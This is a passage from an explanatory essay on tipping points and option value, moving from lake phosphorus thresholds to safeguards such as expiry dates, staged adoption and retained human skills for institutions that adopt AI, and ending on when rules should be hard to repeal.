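Here *R* is the largest amount by which the driver exceeds the threshold, and κ describes how sharply the equilibrium curve bends there. An overshoot four times as large must end in half the time. In the worked example κ is about 3.4, so the load can stay above 0.66 for about 11 time units if it peaks at 0.67, but for only about five if it peaks at 0.70.

This matters most for slow systems. An ice sheet takes centuries or longer to respond, so temporarily exceeding its warming threshold might not commit it to collapse. A rainforest can die back much faster, which leaves less time to reverse an overshoot. The formula also ignores random disturbances, which are especially dangerous while the system has no stable state to return to. People can rely on an overshoot being safe only if they know roughly where the threshold is and can bring the driver down on schedule.

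Reducing a lake's phosphorus may take decades. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, simulated a lake with settings based on Lake Mendota. Even if managers could act quickly and forcefully, they needed at least 20 years' warning to reduce the chance of a shift to below 5 per cent. The warning they needed rose exponentially as action became slower. After a shift, the lake cleared fairly quickly if the phosphorus had come from an industrial pipe that managers could turn off, but much more slowly if it had come from farmland.

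### What it is worth to keep a choice open

If warnings are unreliable, people have to decide how much to give up to avoid a change they might be unable to undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that anyone who makes an irreversible choice loses the chance to use what they learn later, and that a simple comparison of averages leaves out this loss. The value of keeping that chance is called *option value*.

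Suppose a city can hand its benefits office to an AI system now or wait one period. Handing it over now gains 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system is equally likely to turn out good, with a gain of 40, or bad, with a loss of 30.

| Choice | If the system is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, permanently | 50 | −20 | 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 40 | −30 | 5 |
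| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Adopt now, with an exit that costs 12 | 50 | −2 | 24 |

If the city ignores the chance to learn, adopting now is worth 15 and waiting is worth only 5. If it will learn which kind of system it has, waiting is worth 20 and becomes the better choice. The option value is the difference of 15 between the second and third rows. But the best choice in the table is to adopt now with an affordable way out, which beats waiting as long as the exit costs less than 20. Making a change reversible can therefore be a reason to go ahead sooner.

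The argument for waiting fails if the city is unlikely to learn anything. In this example, waiting is better than permanent adoption only if the chance of finding out in time is more than two-thirds. The argument also fails if waiting means giving up a large gain. If the first-period gain were above 15 instead of 10, the city should adopt at once, even if adoption were permanent.

Sometimes a city can learn about a system only by using it, so waiting teaches it nothing. It could instead hand over a tenth of its cases. If this trial showed how the full system would behave, it would be worth 19.5 on average, nearly as much as free information, even if the city could never take those cases back.

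These examples involve yes-or-no choices. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when people choose how much of something to do, such as how much to pollute, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less caution. Someone who expects to learn more and be able to adjust later may reasonably take a larger risk now.

### How much phosphorus is safe?

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock studied a choice of this kind in 1999. Farming and other activities that send phosphorus into a lake are profitable, but the lake loses value if it turns murky. The researchers calculated the phosphorus input that would bring the greatest total benefit over time, giving future benefits less weight than present ones.

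If managers know exactly how the lake works and can control it immediately, they can aim fairly close to the threshold. In reality, the weather changes the input from year to year, policies take effect late, and nobody knows the lake's properties exactly. Each of these complications usually lowered the best input. The three authors concluded that targets should be lower than those from models that omit them, even if the only goal is to maximize economic benefit.

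Setting the load too high can do more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.76, each 0.01 of load earns 1 unit of profit, and tipping the lake costs 40 units. A load of 0.66, the best guess of the threshold, earns 66 but has an even chance of tipping the lake, so it is worth 46 on average. A load of 0.56 earns 56 with no risk, and is the best choice. If tipping cost less than 20, however, a higher load would be better on average. The right safety margin therefore depends on the harm from tipping as well as the uncertainty about the threshold.

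Managers need a margin even if they know the threshold, because policies take time to work. If the load rises by 0.005 a year and a new policy takes ten years to stop the rise, they have to act by the time the load reaches 0.61. At that load λ is still about 0.68, so they would have to act before most monitoring programmes could detect a signal.

### Safeguards for institutions that use AI

Nobody knows the thresholds for institutions or for dependence on AI, if there are any. People can still keep a safety margin or preserve the means of going back.

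**Expiry dates.** A law's reversal threshold is easier to reach if the law lapses unless legislators renew it. In the parliament of 100 described earlier, a law that takes 67 votes to repeal survives until its supporters drop to 33. If it also needs 51 votes for renewal every few years, it ends at the next renewal once they drop to 50. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, and suggests that some could be set by an amount of computation instead of years. That would make sense if AI sped up events so much that 20 years was too long to wait.

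Expiry dates can also make agreement easier. Countries set up Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought argues that the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates lead to repeated bargaining and create uncertainty for anyone who has to plan ahead. Renewal can also become routine. Some of the surveillance powers that the US Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date also offers no protection if an AI system keeps enforcing the law after that date.

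**Staged adoption.** If hospitals or regions adopt a system at different times, later adopters stay further from the forward threshold and provide a comparison, like the lake next to Peter Lake. They also keep staff who could teach the old methods. However, people there wait longer for any benefits.

A trial can also miss a tipping point that depends on how many people take part. In the earlier model of adoption, a trial with an incentive of 0.28 would have made incentives look almost ineffective, although about 0.29 was enough to get nearly everyone to adopt.

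Keeping manual procedures, written records and trained staff preserves people's ability to intervene after a failure. Park and colleagues recommend using training, documentation and apprenticeships to keep *ε*, the ability to relearn a lost skill, above about 0.10. In their equation, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.10 halves the time needed to regain half of full capability, to about 45 time units. This spare capacity costs money and may never be used, so it is tempting to cut when budgets are tight.

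Another alternative, suggested by Forethought, is to buy military AI from several providers so that no single company's systems can determine who holds power. This costs more and makes the systems harder to run together, and it helps only if they don't share a fault.

Regular practice without AI keeps skill from falling towards the point where recovery becomes slow or fails. Park and colleagues simulated a rule requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI. With an AI of capability 0.9, average human capability ended at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule.

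This is the "92% more capability" in their abstract, a figure that is easy to misread because people still ended with less than a third of full capability. The paper's introduction, however, says such rules preserve most of it. People also remained below 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient. It took a 40 per cent rule to raise capability to 0.528.

The result also assumes that AI can do only about 70 per cent of tasks, so people get some practice on the rest. If AI could do everything and people delegated all they were allowed to, the first equation (with *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03) implies that they would have to do more than 37.5 per cent of the work themselves to keep any substantial skill, so a 20 per cent rule would achieve almost nothing. None of these percentages comes from measuring how much practice people need.

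There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator already encourages airlines to have pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Park and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent rule would reduce productivity by roughly a fifth on the days without AI. In medicine, the rule would also harm patients if doctors found fewer growths on those days, though simulators could reduce that risk. The rule might not be worthwhile for skills that return quickly after a break.

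Giving more than one body the power to repeal protects the ability to intervene if one institution fails or falls under a single leader's control, but only if each body can act alone. Suppose a parliament and a constitutional court each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being willing to end a harmful arrangement in a given term. If either can end it, the chance of repeal is 51 per cent. If both must agree, the chance is 9 per cent. Poland's situation after 2023 was closer to this second case.

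The drawback is that good arrangements also become easier to end, and the two bodies may issue conflicting orders. For an AI system that enforces laws, one compromise is to let either body suspend it but require both to restart it. An opponent could then shut the system down by capturing only one body, so the compromise suits systems whose absence does less harm than their misuse.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

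All these safeguards give up something now to make a future correction easier, but some losses from delay are permanent too. A patient who dies while a regulator collects more evidence cannot benefit from a later approval. A government that puts off cutting emissions until it is sure about an ice sheet may act too late to stop the ice from melting. In such cases each choice permanently rules out an option, and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry argument alone is not enough to determine which loss matters more.

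If a cautious country delays a technology and a less cautious rival uses it to gain lasting power, the delay has also removed the options it was meant to preserve. Forethought recommends slowing a very rapid advance in AI but also suggests speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies do not come to dominate. These aims can conflict. Forethought argues that the leaders of both the United States and China would probably prefer slower change to an economy that doubled every six months, and that neither could hide a breach of an agreement for long. It also acknowledges that a country might break its promise, hoping to leap ahead before its rival found out.

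### Rules that people want to be hard to repeal

Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people, and he was not thinking of enslaved people when he said this. Under his rule, the amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 would have lapsed in 1884 unless the country renewed it. By then federal troops had stopped protecting Black voters in the South, and many of the people whose freedom was at stake could not safely vote.

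An expiry date would have been a bad safeguard for a ban on slavery. Reversing the ban would have taken freedom from people who had little power to prevent it, and there was no realistic prospect of learning that slavery was acceptable. The ban also leaves far more choices open than it closes, since the people it protects can decide how to live.

But people with terrible aims have sought permanence with equal confidence. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it for it to take effect. If enough had, abolishing slavery by constitutional means four years later would have been much harder.

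Being confident that a rule is right is therefore a weak reason to make it permanent. The case for permanence is stronger for rules that protect people's ability to object, vote and leave, because later generations need those abilities to correct other mistakes. It is weakest where people know little. Forethought's examples are the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space, which it says nobody is yet wise enough to settle permanently.

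A rule can also be hard to repeal without being permanent. Sweden's parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. An ordinary majority is enough each time, so the procedure stops amendments that have only brief support, but not those that voters continue to want.
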